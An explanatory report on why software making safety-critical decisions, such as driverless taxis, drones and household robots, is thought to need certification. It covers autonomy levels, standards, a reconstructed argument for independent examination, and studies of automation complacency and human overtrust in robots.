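# Why software that takes safety-critical decisions is thought to need formal certification

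## Autonomy, reliability and certification: the basic terms

Certification is an independent body's finding that a product, person or organisation complies with the rules that apply to it. Authorities have long certified aircraft and railway equipment, and later the software inside them. They now face software that makes decisions without supervision in driverless taxis, drones and household robots. In *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) argue that people rely on such software for their safety, security or privacy, but few can tell whether it is trustworthy. They propose certifying it, using mathematical proof as evidence where possible.

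*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of certifying skill to the craft guilds of twelfth-century European cities, where membership was evidence of a craftsman's ability. Most of the terms in the modern debate are everyday words, and several have two technical meanings.

### Autonomy, its level and its scope

Fisher and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. A mobile robot that a person steers by remote control is not autonomous. It is partly autonomous if its control unit picks the path towards a goal the operator sets. Fisher and colleagues do not claim that the boundary is sharp, and they grant that even a thermostat makes decisions of a kind.

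In *Assured Autonomy Survey*, Rouff and Watkins (2022) found no clear agreement among researchers on when a system counts as autonomous. Some writers distinguish an autonomous system, which governs itself, from an automated one, which replaces a routine manual process with a fixed series of steps. Others prefer a scale, such as the well-known ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At the first level, an operator controls everything; at the tenth, the system decides whether to do the job, does it if so, and decides whether to tell the operator. Rouff and Watkins suggest that autonomy arguably begins at the seventh level, where the system does the whole job and reports afterwards.

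The motor industry's standard-setters have given up on the word. ISO and SAE International (2021), in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, list "autonomous" among their deprecated terms and grade "driving automation" from Level 0 to Level 5 instead. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and SAE International is an association of engineers.)

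A system's autonomy has a level, which is how little a person has to watch it, and a scope, which is how many tasks it covers on its own. Fisher and colleagues grade the level on a seven-point scale, roughly modelled on the one for cars. Under what they call partial autonomy, the system is in control but the operator must monitor it and be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator may look away but must still respond to a request for help. High autonomy means the operator can leave the system alone in certain circumstances, such as within a certain area, and full autonomy means nobody ever needs to intervene.

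A robot vacuum cleaner has a high level of autonomy but a narrow scope. It runs without its owner's help except when it needs to be set up, emptied or freed after getting stuck, but it only crosses a floor and avoids obstacles. A model that also schedules its cleaning around the household's habits has a wider scope at the same level.

A driverless taxi has a far wider scope than the vacuum cleaner, since it has to steer, brake, recognise and respond to other road users, plan manoeuvres and signal, all within traffic law. Its level, though, may be no higher. ISO and SAE International give as one example of Level 4, "high driving automation", a vehicle that carries ride-hailing customers inside a geo-fenced area, one bounded on a digital map. Nobody on board has to be ready to drive. If a vital part fails, the vehicle itself must reach a safe stop, for instance by switching on its hazard lights,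 pulling over to the shoulder, parking and calling for help. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as place, weather and speed, its operational design domain, and a Level 5 car would have no such limits.

Designers can trade the range of tasks a system performs against its level of autonomy. Each added task may be one the system cannot manage alone, so a system with fewer tasks can often work with less supervision.

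The driving levels also describe a design, and people may not behave as the design assumes. Under the ISO and SAE International definition, someone who stops watching the road while a Level 1 cruise control holds the speed still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". A level therefore specifies who is supposed to be watching the road, but not whether anyone is.

### What it means for a system to work properly

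The vacuum cleaner and the taxi can have the same level of autonomy, but their failures can have very different consequences. Fisher and colleagues define a function as safety-critical if its failure could cause death, serious damage to property or damage to the environment. A taxi's braking clearly qualifies. They rate the vacuum cleaner's safety-criticality as low because the worst outcome they foresee is someone tripping over it when it has stopped in an odd place, and they assume that people at home can see it and step round it. Borderline cases are a matter of judgement. Fisher and colleagues also call automated share-trading systems safety-critical because they can disrupt financial markets, which stretches their definition a good deal.

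Reliability is the degree to which a system consistently meets its requirements. For a system that makes decisions, this includes making good ones in unusual situations. A good decision usually follows a rule, such as stopping at a red light, but occasionally it breaks one. For example, a car may need to drive briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues deliberately leave the question of what makes a decision good to philosophers and psychologists.

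Reliability is judged against requirements, so a system with bad requirements could be perfectly reliable and still useless or dangerous. This makes the specification, the precise statement of what a system must and must not do, very important. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic controller whose specification is to keep the airspace free of conflicts. It could comply by grounding every aircraft. To rule that out, the specification must state how much traffic the system has to handle and how long a flight may wait for clearance. It must also include rules that nobody would think of telling a human controller, such as never to direct two planes into each other. Rules for people leave a lot unstated because the people who write them can count on the reader's common sense and professional habits, which software lacks unless an engineer builds them in.

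Engineers often conflate verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification, and any simplified model the engineers used, suit the system's real use and surroundings. In the air traffic example, the controller that grounds every aircraft would pass verification against its first, careless specification, but validation should catch the problem.

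Professional certifiers use "verification" and "validation" slightly differently from engineers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary of their field, defines verification as confirming that something is true, such as a claim about results already obtained, and validation as confirming that something is plausible for an intended use. (IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets electrical standards.) The rest of this report uses the engineers' meanings.

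### Laws, standards and the people who check

Legislatures pass laws that set the general framework within which a system may operate. Public authorities fill in the detail and oversee compliance. Fisher and colleagues use "regulations" for all the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets down for safe design and operation. The maker must apply these regulations when designing the product, and the operator must apply them when running it.

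A standard is a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. It may set out what a product must be like or how to test it. Panels of experts usually write standards, and bodies such as ISO and IEC publish them. Makers normally follow them by choice. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains that a voluntary standard becomes a technical regulation only when a regulatory authority refers to it. Under SAE's rules, for example, use of the driving levels is "entirely voluntary". There are a vast number of standards, and Fisher and colleagues point out that many are never used by any regulator.

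The value of complying with a standard depends on what the standard covers. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two ways to write a standard for water pipes. A performance standard sets the pressure a pipe must withstand and the test for it, but lets the maker choose the material. A design standard requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, so a maker cannot use steel even if the steel pipe works better. The primer recommends performance standards where possible. In its other example, a standard meant to ensure that coffee pots are electrically safe deals only with the cord, so a pot can meet the standard in full and still have a dangerous heating element. A certificate for an autonomous system can have the same gap if its standard covers the brakes and sensors but not the system's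 decisions.

Carnahan and Phelps distinguish several steps in checking a product against a standard or regulation. First, someone gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit. Then someone reviews the evidence and decides whether the product meets the requirements. If it does, a formal statement follows, which certifiers call an attestation. Testing can therefore support a certificate but doesn't amount to one by itself. Later checks, known as surveillance, keep the statement valid over time. Accreditation bodies assess whether the certifiers themselves are competent and impartial.

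Who makes the final statement matters a good deal, and there are three common arrangements:

- Under self-certification, the maker declares that its own product complies, and nobody else has to approve it before sale. ISO/IEC call this a "declaration", and checks by an outside consultant still count as the maker's own if the consultant acts on the maker's behalf and under its control.
- Under third-party certification, a body that is independent of the maker, and has no interest in the product as a user, examines it and issues the statement.
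- Under type approval, a public authority approves a design, and until it does, the maker may not sell any product built to that design.

The last two can overlap. Rail authorities, for instance, rely on outside institutions to assess whether equipment conforms to the standards.

Experts define "certification" somewhat differently. ISO/IEC defines it as any attestation by a third party, and the requirements can be anything that somebody has stated, including a voluntary standard. It also lists consumer-protection regulators among the organisations that represent users, which makes those regulators second parties. Fisher and colleagues tie certification to regulations. They regard it as more a legal assessment than a scientific one, and expect a regulator to carry it out in most cases. Here, certification includes the work of both regulators and private certifiers, because someone who cannot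 judge a system and wants an outside opinion mainly needs a judge who is not the maker.

Either way, the maker may have to present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

### Two senses of "formal"

The phrase "formal certification" causes confusion because "formal" has two meanings. In ordinary official language, a formal procedure follows set rules and ends in a recognised decision. Carnahan and Phelps use this sense when they write that buyers have come to depend on "formal methods and procedures", such as tests, inspections and certificates, to make sure that products meet their needs. In computer science, formal methods are mathematically rigorous techniques for specifying, designing and checking systems. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model or program has a precisely stated property. Fisher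 and colleagues use both senses in one paper, first writing of the "formal process" that a system must undergo to be certified and later describing formal methods as the most solid way to certify it.

A system can have either official approval or formal proof without the other. Railway software, for example, is approved with little formal proof. Developers must test and verify it extensively before it enters service, but Fisher and colleagues report that, because of the cost and complexity, developers formally verify only the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking. The rest of the software is approved on other evidence.

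Software can be formally verified without being certified. Researchers have formally verified the decision-making part of an unmanned aircraft's software against some of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots have to know for their licence. A certifier could use this proof as evidence, but it is not a certificate, because producing it required no decision by an authority. Fisher and colleagues thought it unlikely at the time that anyone would certify systems of this sort. They also call such an analysis necessary but not sufficient, since a good pilot must cope with situations the rules don't cover.

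From here on, "certification" by itself means the official procedure, and "formal verification" or "proof" means the mathematical kind of evidence.

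## The argument from delegation to certification

Fisher and colleagues lead up to the question of certification with a short history of tools in four stages. At each stage, people delegate a little more to their tools.

### What a person still supplies at each stage

At the first stage, a person fully controls the tool and makes all the judgements about how to use it. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a hammer, whose owner knows how it works and follows the rule against using it as a weapon on other people, but might break that rule if their family were in danger.

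At the second stage, the person hands over some of the operation, such as holding a car's speed or keeping it in its lane. Users gain efficiency but give up some control. As tools grow into systems with many parts, users also understand less about how the parts work, and few drivers could explain what happens between the brake pedal and the wheels. But the driver still has to notice when the speed limit changes and decide whether an emergency justifies ignoring it.

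At the third stage, the person also delegates the job of following the rules. A self-driving car has to take this on, because if it steered and braked but left the traffic laws to its passenger, it would still need a driver. The person now has to use judgement only when something goes wrong that the rules don't cover, such as a software failure in a dangerous spot or a choice between two harms. This is difficult because such situations are rare and come without warning, and Fisher and colleagues point out that by then the driver may have lost concentration or even fallen asleep.

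At the fourth stage, software replaces the person, and nobody in the vehicle handles exceptions. Driverless taxis have only partly reached this stage, because they still rely on remote human help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis there are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. So many requests came in that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers while traffic built up around them.

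Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, discusses the episode in written evidence to the US Senate, *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026). He regards the company as the driver of its cars, acting through its machines and its remote staff. On this view, the fourth stage still involves human judgement, but it now comes from engineers who decide in advance what the car should do and from a small number of people at screens, not from the passenger.

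### The argument in five steps

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction of Fisher and colleagues' case for certification, which they never set out in this form. Some steps are closer to their own claims than others.

1. People come to depend on an autonomous system for their safety, security or privacy.
2. The system meets situations that nobody listed in advance.
3. The people who depend on it cannot tell whether it decides well.
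4. The maker's word and ordinary testing do not settle the matter.
5. An independent body can establish what users cannot.

The conclusion that an independent body should examine the system requires one more premise, that the knowledge gained is worth the expense of the examination and the delay to a product that might save lives.

Steps 1 and 3 come almost directly from Fisher and colleagues, who reason that most users cannot judge such systems because they do not know how they work. This inference is a little too quick. People who can't cook can still judge a restaurant, because they can eat there often and easily tell whether the food is good. Not knowing how a system works matters much more when failures are rare and serious, since a user may then have hundreds of good experiences with a bad system. Experiments and surveys are needed to establish how well users judge in practice.

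Step 2 also comes from Fisher and colleagues, who observe that existing approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will stay the same for the life of the system. On a busy street, it is very hard to identify every hazard beforehand, and software that keeps learning in service can develop new ways to fail.

The San Francisco power cut complicates this step because someone had foreseen that situation. Smith notes that a federal advisory committee had warned a year earlier about driverless cars meeting dead traffic lights while communications with their human advisers were slow. Waymo had prepared for individual signals to fail, but not for so many at once. An outside examiner can help a good deal with situations that others foresaw but the maker did not prepare for, by bringing a longer list of situations to check. It's much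 less clear what an examiner can do about situations nobody foresaw.

Step 4's claim about testing comes from Fisher and colleagues, who stress that testing can show some desirable behaviours but can never show that undesirable ones are absent. Its claim about the maker's word fills a gap in their case, and Smith supplies two examples. In 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise was involved in seriously injuring a pedestrian. Cruise showed regulators a video in which a human driver hit her first, but it did not show or mention that its own car had then dragged her about 20 feet. It later paid a criminal fine. Tesla insisted for years that it lacked key data about a fatal 2019 crash involving its driver-assistance system, until an independent expert recovered the data from the car. Two cases cannot show how often makers mislead people, but they show that a maker's account can leave out what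 a regulator needs to know.

Step 5 gets the least argument. Fisher and colleagues include an independent body in their definition of certification and ask how it could certify these systems, not whether it could. They also say that the standards and regulations of the time were not ready for full autonomy. Independence does not guarantee close scrutiny. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*, a study for the European Commission, complained that regulators in the United States and Britain cleared medical devices for sale by reviewing documents without testing the devices. The documents did not have to include a study of whether staff could use the device correctly.

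A certificate can also become outdated. Kusnirakova and Buhnova (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Higher Trust and Ethical Safeguarding of Autonomous Systems*, object that a vehicle is typically certified based on a fixed set of tests and its condition at one moment, usually when it is made. Its software may change the following month. Only seven of the recent motoring standards they reviewed provided for updates to an already certified system.

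Smith offers an alternative to step 5. Establishing the safety of a driving system directly would take millions of miles on real roads, so he thinks the best available proxy is the trustworthiness of the company behind it. A trustworthy company explains what it is doing, why it believes this to be reasonably safe, and why the public can believe it. If he is right, the examiner should spend less time on the car and more on the company. His proposal still resembles certification in part, because he wants the company's data to be open to checking, and someone outside the company has to do that.

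### Safety, security and privacy

The first step groups safety, security and privacy together, but they fail in different ways, and a certifier has to look for different things for each.

Safety failures are usually visible, since somebody gets hurt or something breaks. Security failures need an adversary, and Leverett and colleagues describe the security engineer's task as giving ordinary and even vulnerable users reasonable protection against "a capable motivated opponent", which they consider much harder than making a car crashworthy. A privacy failure can go unnoticed, because the person whose data leaks may carry on as before.

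Leverett and colleagues contrast plane crashes, which are highly public, with medical device accidents, which happen one at a time, mostly to patients who are already very ill. Some versions of one infusion pump used the 2 and 0 keys to raise and lower the dose, while others with the same model number used 5 and 0. The US Food and Drug Administration appeared never to have recalled a pump over confusing controls, although pump accidents had killed patients. In 2015, however, it told hospitals to stop using a different pump, a year after a researcher showed that an attacker could change its dose settings over wifi. As far as Leverett and colleagues knew, no such attack had killed anyone in a hospital.

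Suppose a household assistant controls the front-door lock, makes payments, and keeps the family's calendar, messages and health records. A certifier concerned with safety might worry that the lock could jam shut during a fire. The family would notice this at once. An engineer can list likely causes, such as a power cut, a flat battery or a lost network connection, and test the lock under each one. The list may be incomplete, but these faults happen by accident.

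A burglar, by contrast, looks for whatever the engineer left out. A door that opens to a recording of the owner's voice is insecure, even if nobody has ever played one by accident. Payment systems have the same weakness. Fisher and colleagues suggest using a runtime monitor, a separate program that watches the running system, to block any payment above a set amount. That would catch a misplaced decimal point, but a thief who learned the limit could take the money in smaller sums. The certifier therefore needs people who will try to break in, and needs to reassess the system when somebody discovers a new method of attack.

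Suppose the assistant also sends the family's calendar to an advertising company. The door still locks and the bills still get paid, so nothing prompts a complaint, and the problem will never appear in an accident record. The certifier has to trace where the data goes. If the calendar later reaches the burglar, the privacy failure becomes a security failure, because the calendar shows when the house is empty.

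The three aims can also conflict. Fisher and colleagues think that an assistant should normally keep health records private, but should call for help and share them with first-aiders if its user seems to be unconscious. Someone then has to decide whether to unlock the door, which would let a paramedic reach the user but could also let in someone pretending to be a paramedic. A separate certificate for each aim could be accurate without settling whether safety or security should take priority here.

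These differences affect how strong the argument's steps are. With safety, users and regulators may eventually learn from accidents, so step 3 weakens over time, at least where somebody collects the reports. With security, a clean record is weak evidence, because it may only mean that no competent attacker has tried yet. Step 3 is probably strongest for privacy, where users may learn nothing from experience, although the harm is often less grave than a death.

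### Why a system acted, as well as what it did

Fisher and colleagues argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system did something. Their example is two cars, each driving at 70 where the limit is 50. A speed camera would record the same offence for both, but the first car has the wrong limit stored for that road, while the second has calculated that speeding for a moment is the best or only way to avoid an accident.

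The reason matters because a certificate is about future behaviour. The first car will speed again wherever its information is wrong, whether or not there is danger, and fixing it means correcting its maps or its reading of signs. The second will speed again only when it calculates that a crash is coming. Whether that needs fixing depends on how good the calculation is and on the law. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, did not allow drivers to break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the grounds that nobody may endanger one person to save another. The second car would therefore have needed correcting in Germany even if its calculation was perfect.

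Waymo's taxis provide a real pair of this kind. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company had found a software issue behind incidents in which its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. It updated the software in November 2025. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, another of its cars stopped for a school bus and then passed it while the stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt. This time the cause was at least partly different. According to the NTSB, the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car had sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" and the assistant had answered "No". To a bystander, this would have looked like the fault that Waymo had already tried to fix, but a wrong answer from a person calls for changes to training, to the video the assistant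 sees, or to how much weight the car gives the reply.

Even a certifier who wants only an accident rate seems to need the reasons behind a system's decisions, because last year's rate applies to next year's roads only if the same causes are at work, and logs cover only what has already happened. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that a certificate based on records of a system's operation would establish that the observed runs met the rules, but not that future runs will.

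The reasons for an autonomous system's decisions can be hard to examine because, as Fisher and colleagues admit, the way it reaches them may be opaque. They recommend building systems so that high-level decisions happen in a separate part with explicit goals and beliefs that an examiner can inspect. Their three-layer framework of reactions, rules and principles serves this purpose. This advice is for designers, and it does little to help a certifier who receives a finished system built some other way.

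### Deriving requirements from human licences

To certify a system, an examiner must first know what to require of it. Fisher and colleagues propose starting with the people who do the job now, because where a person needs a licence, somebody has already thought about what competence involves. They add that the fields where people need licences are also the most likely to need certified software.

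The idea is older than their paper. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* (Degroat, 2015) reported a proposal by Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan to make self-driving vehicles pass a licensing test. They said that most driving tests assess vision, knowledge of the rules and physical driving skills. Self-driving cars would vary in these respects as people do, because makers use different sensors, maps and algorithms.

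Fisher and colleagues go further and ask how the examiner should adapt each part of a human test. Simulations can assess physical skill, such as the fine adjustments needed to land a plane. Assessing knowledge needs more care because written exams rely on people's limited memory, which forces them to reason about the subject. Software could store every answer and still be unable to apply any of them. The examiner should therefore set up scenarios in which the right action depends on the knowledge, or use formal verification to show that the system always acts on it.

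Some licensing also covers priorities among rules. Suppose a drone is about to crash and can either stay inside its permitted area, where it will come down among people, or cross into a forbidden area that is empty. A human operator should know to warn air traffic control and cross. If the drone's software represents such priorities explicitly, the examiner can verify them. Otherwise, the examiner has to stage such situations and watch what the drone does.

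The method also accounts for where the system will work. An autopilot that operates only at cruising altitude does not need to meet the requirements for landing, although every human pilot does. Other requirements do not apply because they concern human traits that have no equivalent in software. Fisher and colleagues give aggression, impulsiveness and a big ego as examples.

The hardest part is what licences leave untested. No examiner checks whether a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. Pilots can also tell from an odd sound or vibration that something is wrong, even if they have never encountered it before. A pilot would notice if a wing came off, so no rule requires the operator to keep checking for both wings. Software might register only the instability and go on choosing manoeuvres that need two wings. Examiners also assume that pilots want to live and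 will not crash on purpose. An autonomous system has no such wish unless its designers build in an equivalent.

This is also why a driving test can be so short. An examiner can infer a great deal about how a learner will drive from perhaps half an hour of observation, because the learner is a human being with years of experience of roads, weather and other people. The examiner could infer much less from half an hour with a car's software. Fortune (2024) reported a later proposal for driving tests for self-driving cars by Henry Liu, also of the University of Michigan, who thought a basic test should be easy for any company ready to deploy on a large scale. Liu acknowledged that no test could prevent all crashes. Such a test would usefully catch plainly incompetent systems, but passing it would be little evidence of how a system handles rare situations.

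All About Industries reported that TÜV, the German group of inspection organisations, tried out a road-test method in Berlin traffic in June 2026 with a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggest that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do. They may well be right, which is a reason for caution, because people could easily assume that a licensed machine has everything they expect of a licensed human driver, including common sense that no examiner tested.

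Fisher and colleagues call their process simple and say that it needs more work. The process gives the certifier good questions about what people take for granted, but no way to know when the list of answers is complete. The problem of unlisted situations from step 2 therefore recurs in the requirements.

### Lifts, antilock brakes and human experts

One objection is that people already trust many machines they do not understand. Few lift passengers could explain the lift's safety gear, and drivers rely on antilock brakes without knowing when the electronics will intervene. If this trust is reasonable, a user's ignorance cannot by itself justify a new requirement.

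As the objection says, people rely on machines they don't understand, but its examples favour certification. Kusnirakova and Buhnova write that the classic way of approving vehicles was enough while cars were purely mechanical and the driver made all the decisions. Once antilock brakes and other complex systems arrived, there were too many possible scenarios to test, so regulators added safety audits of how the system worked and how its maker had developed it. Lifts also undergo official inspection in many countries. Passengers and drivers can rely on these machines without understanding them partly because somebody else has examined them.

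The examples do not show that the same sort of examination would work for a system with a much wider task. Engineers can state quite precisely what an antilock brake must do to keep a wheel from locking, but nobody has a comparable statement for driving across a city. The examples also do not show that approval before sale was enough on its own. Leverett and colleagues write that the United States began regulating car safety believing that crash tests would be enough, then found that it also had to force makers to recall unsafe vehicles.

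A second objection is that it seems unfair to hold software to a higher standard than people. Patients cannot judge their surgeon and passengers cannot judge their pilot, yet no one asks for a mathematical proof that a surgeon or pilot will decide well.

Part of the reply is that surgeons and pilots have licences, so here again an independent judgement stands in for the user's own. But the objection has some force, because that judgement is often less rigorous than the one engineers apply to machines. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, a University of Maryland thesis, describes how US Navy officials clear an aircraft through an engineering process that assumes a qualified pilot will fly it. It describes qualifying the pilot as "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer relies on the pilot's ability to make decisions when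 conditions are abnormal. If trust is good enough for the pilot, the objector can fairly ask why software that does the same job needs more.

The best answer is that the officer has reasons to trust a pilot that don't apply to software. The pilot shares the officer's common sense and will be on board if the aircraft crashes. The pilot is also responsible for the aircraft, and according to the thesis, no human holds that position in an autonomous system. A pilot's bad habit affects only the flights that pilot makes, whereas one version of a program may run in thousands of vehicles and fail in all of them at the same time, much as Waymo's cars all needed help during the same power cut. However, a correction can reach every copy at once, which retraining pilots could not do.

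None of this rules out treating software somewhat like a trainee. The US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) proposes "evidence-based licensure", in which an outside authority would license a system only for the conditions that testing has covered. Evidence would build up as the system is developed and used. In some cases the licence would cover only a particular pairing of person and machine that had proved dependable together. Trust would grow gradually, as it does with people, but the authority would judge when it was justified. It would still have to decide how much good behaviour to require before widening the licence, and a commanding officer's feel for people would not help with that decision.

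## Experiments and surveys: can users judge reliability?

The third step of the argument is that people who depend on an autonomous system cannot tell whether it decides well. Psychologists and engineers have studied this by watching people use robots and asking drivers about their cars, and the results mostly support it. But people also trust some machines too little, and certain designs seem to make users behave more carefully even when they misunderstand the system.

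### Why good experience teaches so little

Suppose one self-driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 trips and another makes one once in 1,000. Someone who takes 500 trips a year has about a 95% chance (0.9999^500) of a year without such a mistake in the better car, and about a 61% chance in the worse one. Most owners of the car that is ten times as dangerous would therefore go the whole year without a dangerous mistake. After a clean year, an owner who began with no idea which car they had should put the chance that it is the better one at only about 61%, but most would probably be more confident than that.

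The sum also assumes that users recognise mistakes, and they often don't. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a pilot study in which people followed a robot through a virtual maze. The researchers tried several ways for the robot to fail and had to drop four because participants could not tell, or took far too long to tell, that anything was wrong. In one, the robot searched everywhere except where the goal was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. In another, the robot almost reached the goal and then repeatedly drove into a wall, but participants did not understand that it was hitting the wall.

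In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the control rooms of process plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it. If a tank springs a leak, for example, a controller that lets in more liquid will keep the level steady, and the operator may see no change until the inlet is fully open and the level starts to drop. Until then, the steady level makes the faulty system look healthy. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to make their failures obvious.

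She also doubted that a person could check a computer's reasoning while it works. A computer can consider more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the person can only ask whether each decision looks acceptable. If the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should be good enough to check it.

This applies less fully to a taxi than to a chemical plant, because a passenger can see the car run a red light. But the passenger is much less likely to notice that the car detected a cyclist half a second late and avoided a collision only by luck.

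### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Being able to recognise mistakes helps only if the user is watching for them. In the best-known of Bainbridge's ironies, designers who think human operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Those include watching for failures and taking over when one happens, which are among the hardest jobs in the plant.

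Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950, which had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators write down readings in a log, but she points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm system itself has stopped working.

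Taking over is no easier. Manual skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced at manual control. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that feel, and must act when the process is behaving oddly and requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

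Psychologists have since named two ways people rely too much on machines. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little, so that its failures go unnoticed. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. A user with this bias may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

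Researchers have offered different explanations for why attention slips. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and a manual task competes with the automated one for their attention. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is too little to do. Their account fits a driver watching an empty motorway. Parasuraman and Manzey's fits a driver answering a text message, which an idle driver can easily start doing.

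Studies of drivers have found similar results. *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on partial automation, in which the car steers and holds its speed but the driver must keep watching. Drivers' attention tends to wane as they use these systems over time, and they text and do other distracting things more often. Drivers who already have their hands on the wheel respond faster when they need to steer. Those who have been driving hands-free tend to drift farther from the middle of the lane when they intervene, much as distracted drivers do.

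Some drivers stop watching the road altogether, like the safety driver of the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman asked the federal car-safety regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 cases show that drivers fall asleep in cars whose makers rely on them as the backup, but not how common this is, because nobody knows how many drivers the cameras missed or how many were awake.

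Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, extends Bainbridge's points to people who oversee AI agents, programs that use language models to carry out office work in many steps. Approving each of an agent's actions is much like keeping the plant operator's log, because a person can click "approve" without reading, just as an operator can copy out a number without noticing it. The agent's user has more time, though, since a request for approval can usually wait, whereas a car drifting out of its lane must be corrected immediately. How often people use that extra time to check anything has to be measured.

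### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology that tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after watching it make mistakes. The researchers expected that people would not.

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment on volunteers, mostly students, who took part one at a time without knowing its purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteer was reading, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an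 alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, now lit up in red, was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way the volunteer had come in.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly.

The researchers then ran smaller studies to find out what would stop people from following the robot, bringing the total number of participants to 42. In some cases, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others, it pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Robinette told R&D World (2016) that 37 of the 42 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left through the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, the five who did not must have been among the 16 in the smaller studies.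 People declined to follow the robot only when it made errors during the emergency itself, and even then some still followed it.

These samples are small. Thirteen people saw the robot fail in the main experiment, and if only 80% of people would follow such a robot, all 13 would still do so about one time in 18. Following it was also not obviously a mistake. The exit at the back was real, and people might reasonably suppose that an emergency robot can guide them in an emergency even if it is bad at finding conference rooms. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, because people there could see that the robot's advice was poor.

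The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. The researchers also suspected that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure.

One of them, Alan Wagner, later argued in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will show how people react in a real emergency. People in danger are tense and confused, and tend to react to a robot without considering how well it performs, which would make overtrust worse outside the laboratory. But he also describes another group's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of evacuees followed the robot. Whether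 people follow a robot evidently depends a great deal on the situation.

The same researchers, Robinette and colleagues, got nearly the opposite result online. For the finished version of the maze study, they recruited 106 people for one experiment and 129 for another through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person went through two mazes against the clock and decided before each one whether to use the robot. The robot went straight to the exit in under 30 seconds, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or drove to a corner with no exit and stopped. The share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53% when it performed badly. People's stated trust also matched their decisions to use the robot fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.745.

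So people can learn from a machine's failure, even a single one, but the maze experiment made this easy. Participants sat safely at a computer, the researchers asked them outright whether they wanted the robot, and the second task was the same as the first. The researchers had also already excluded failures that people could not recognise. A user who faces a subtle fault, in a hurry and in an unfamiliar situation, has none of these advantages, and would most want somebody else's judgement about such faults.

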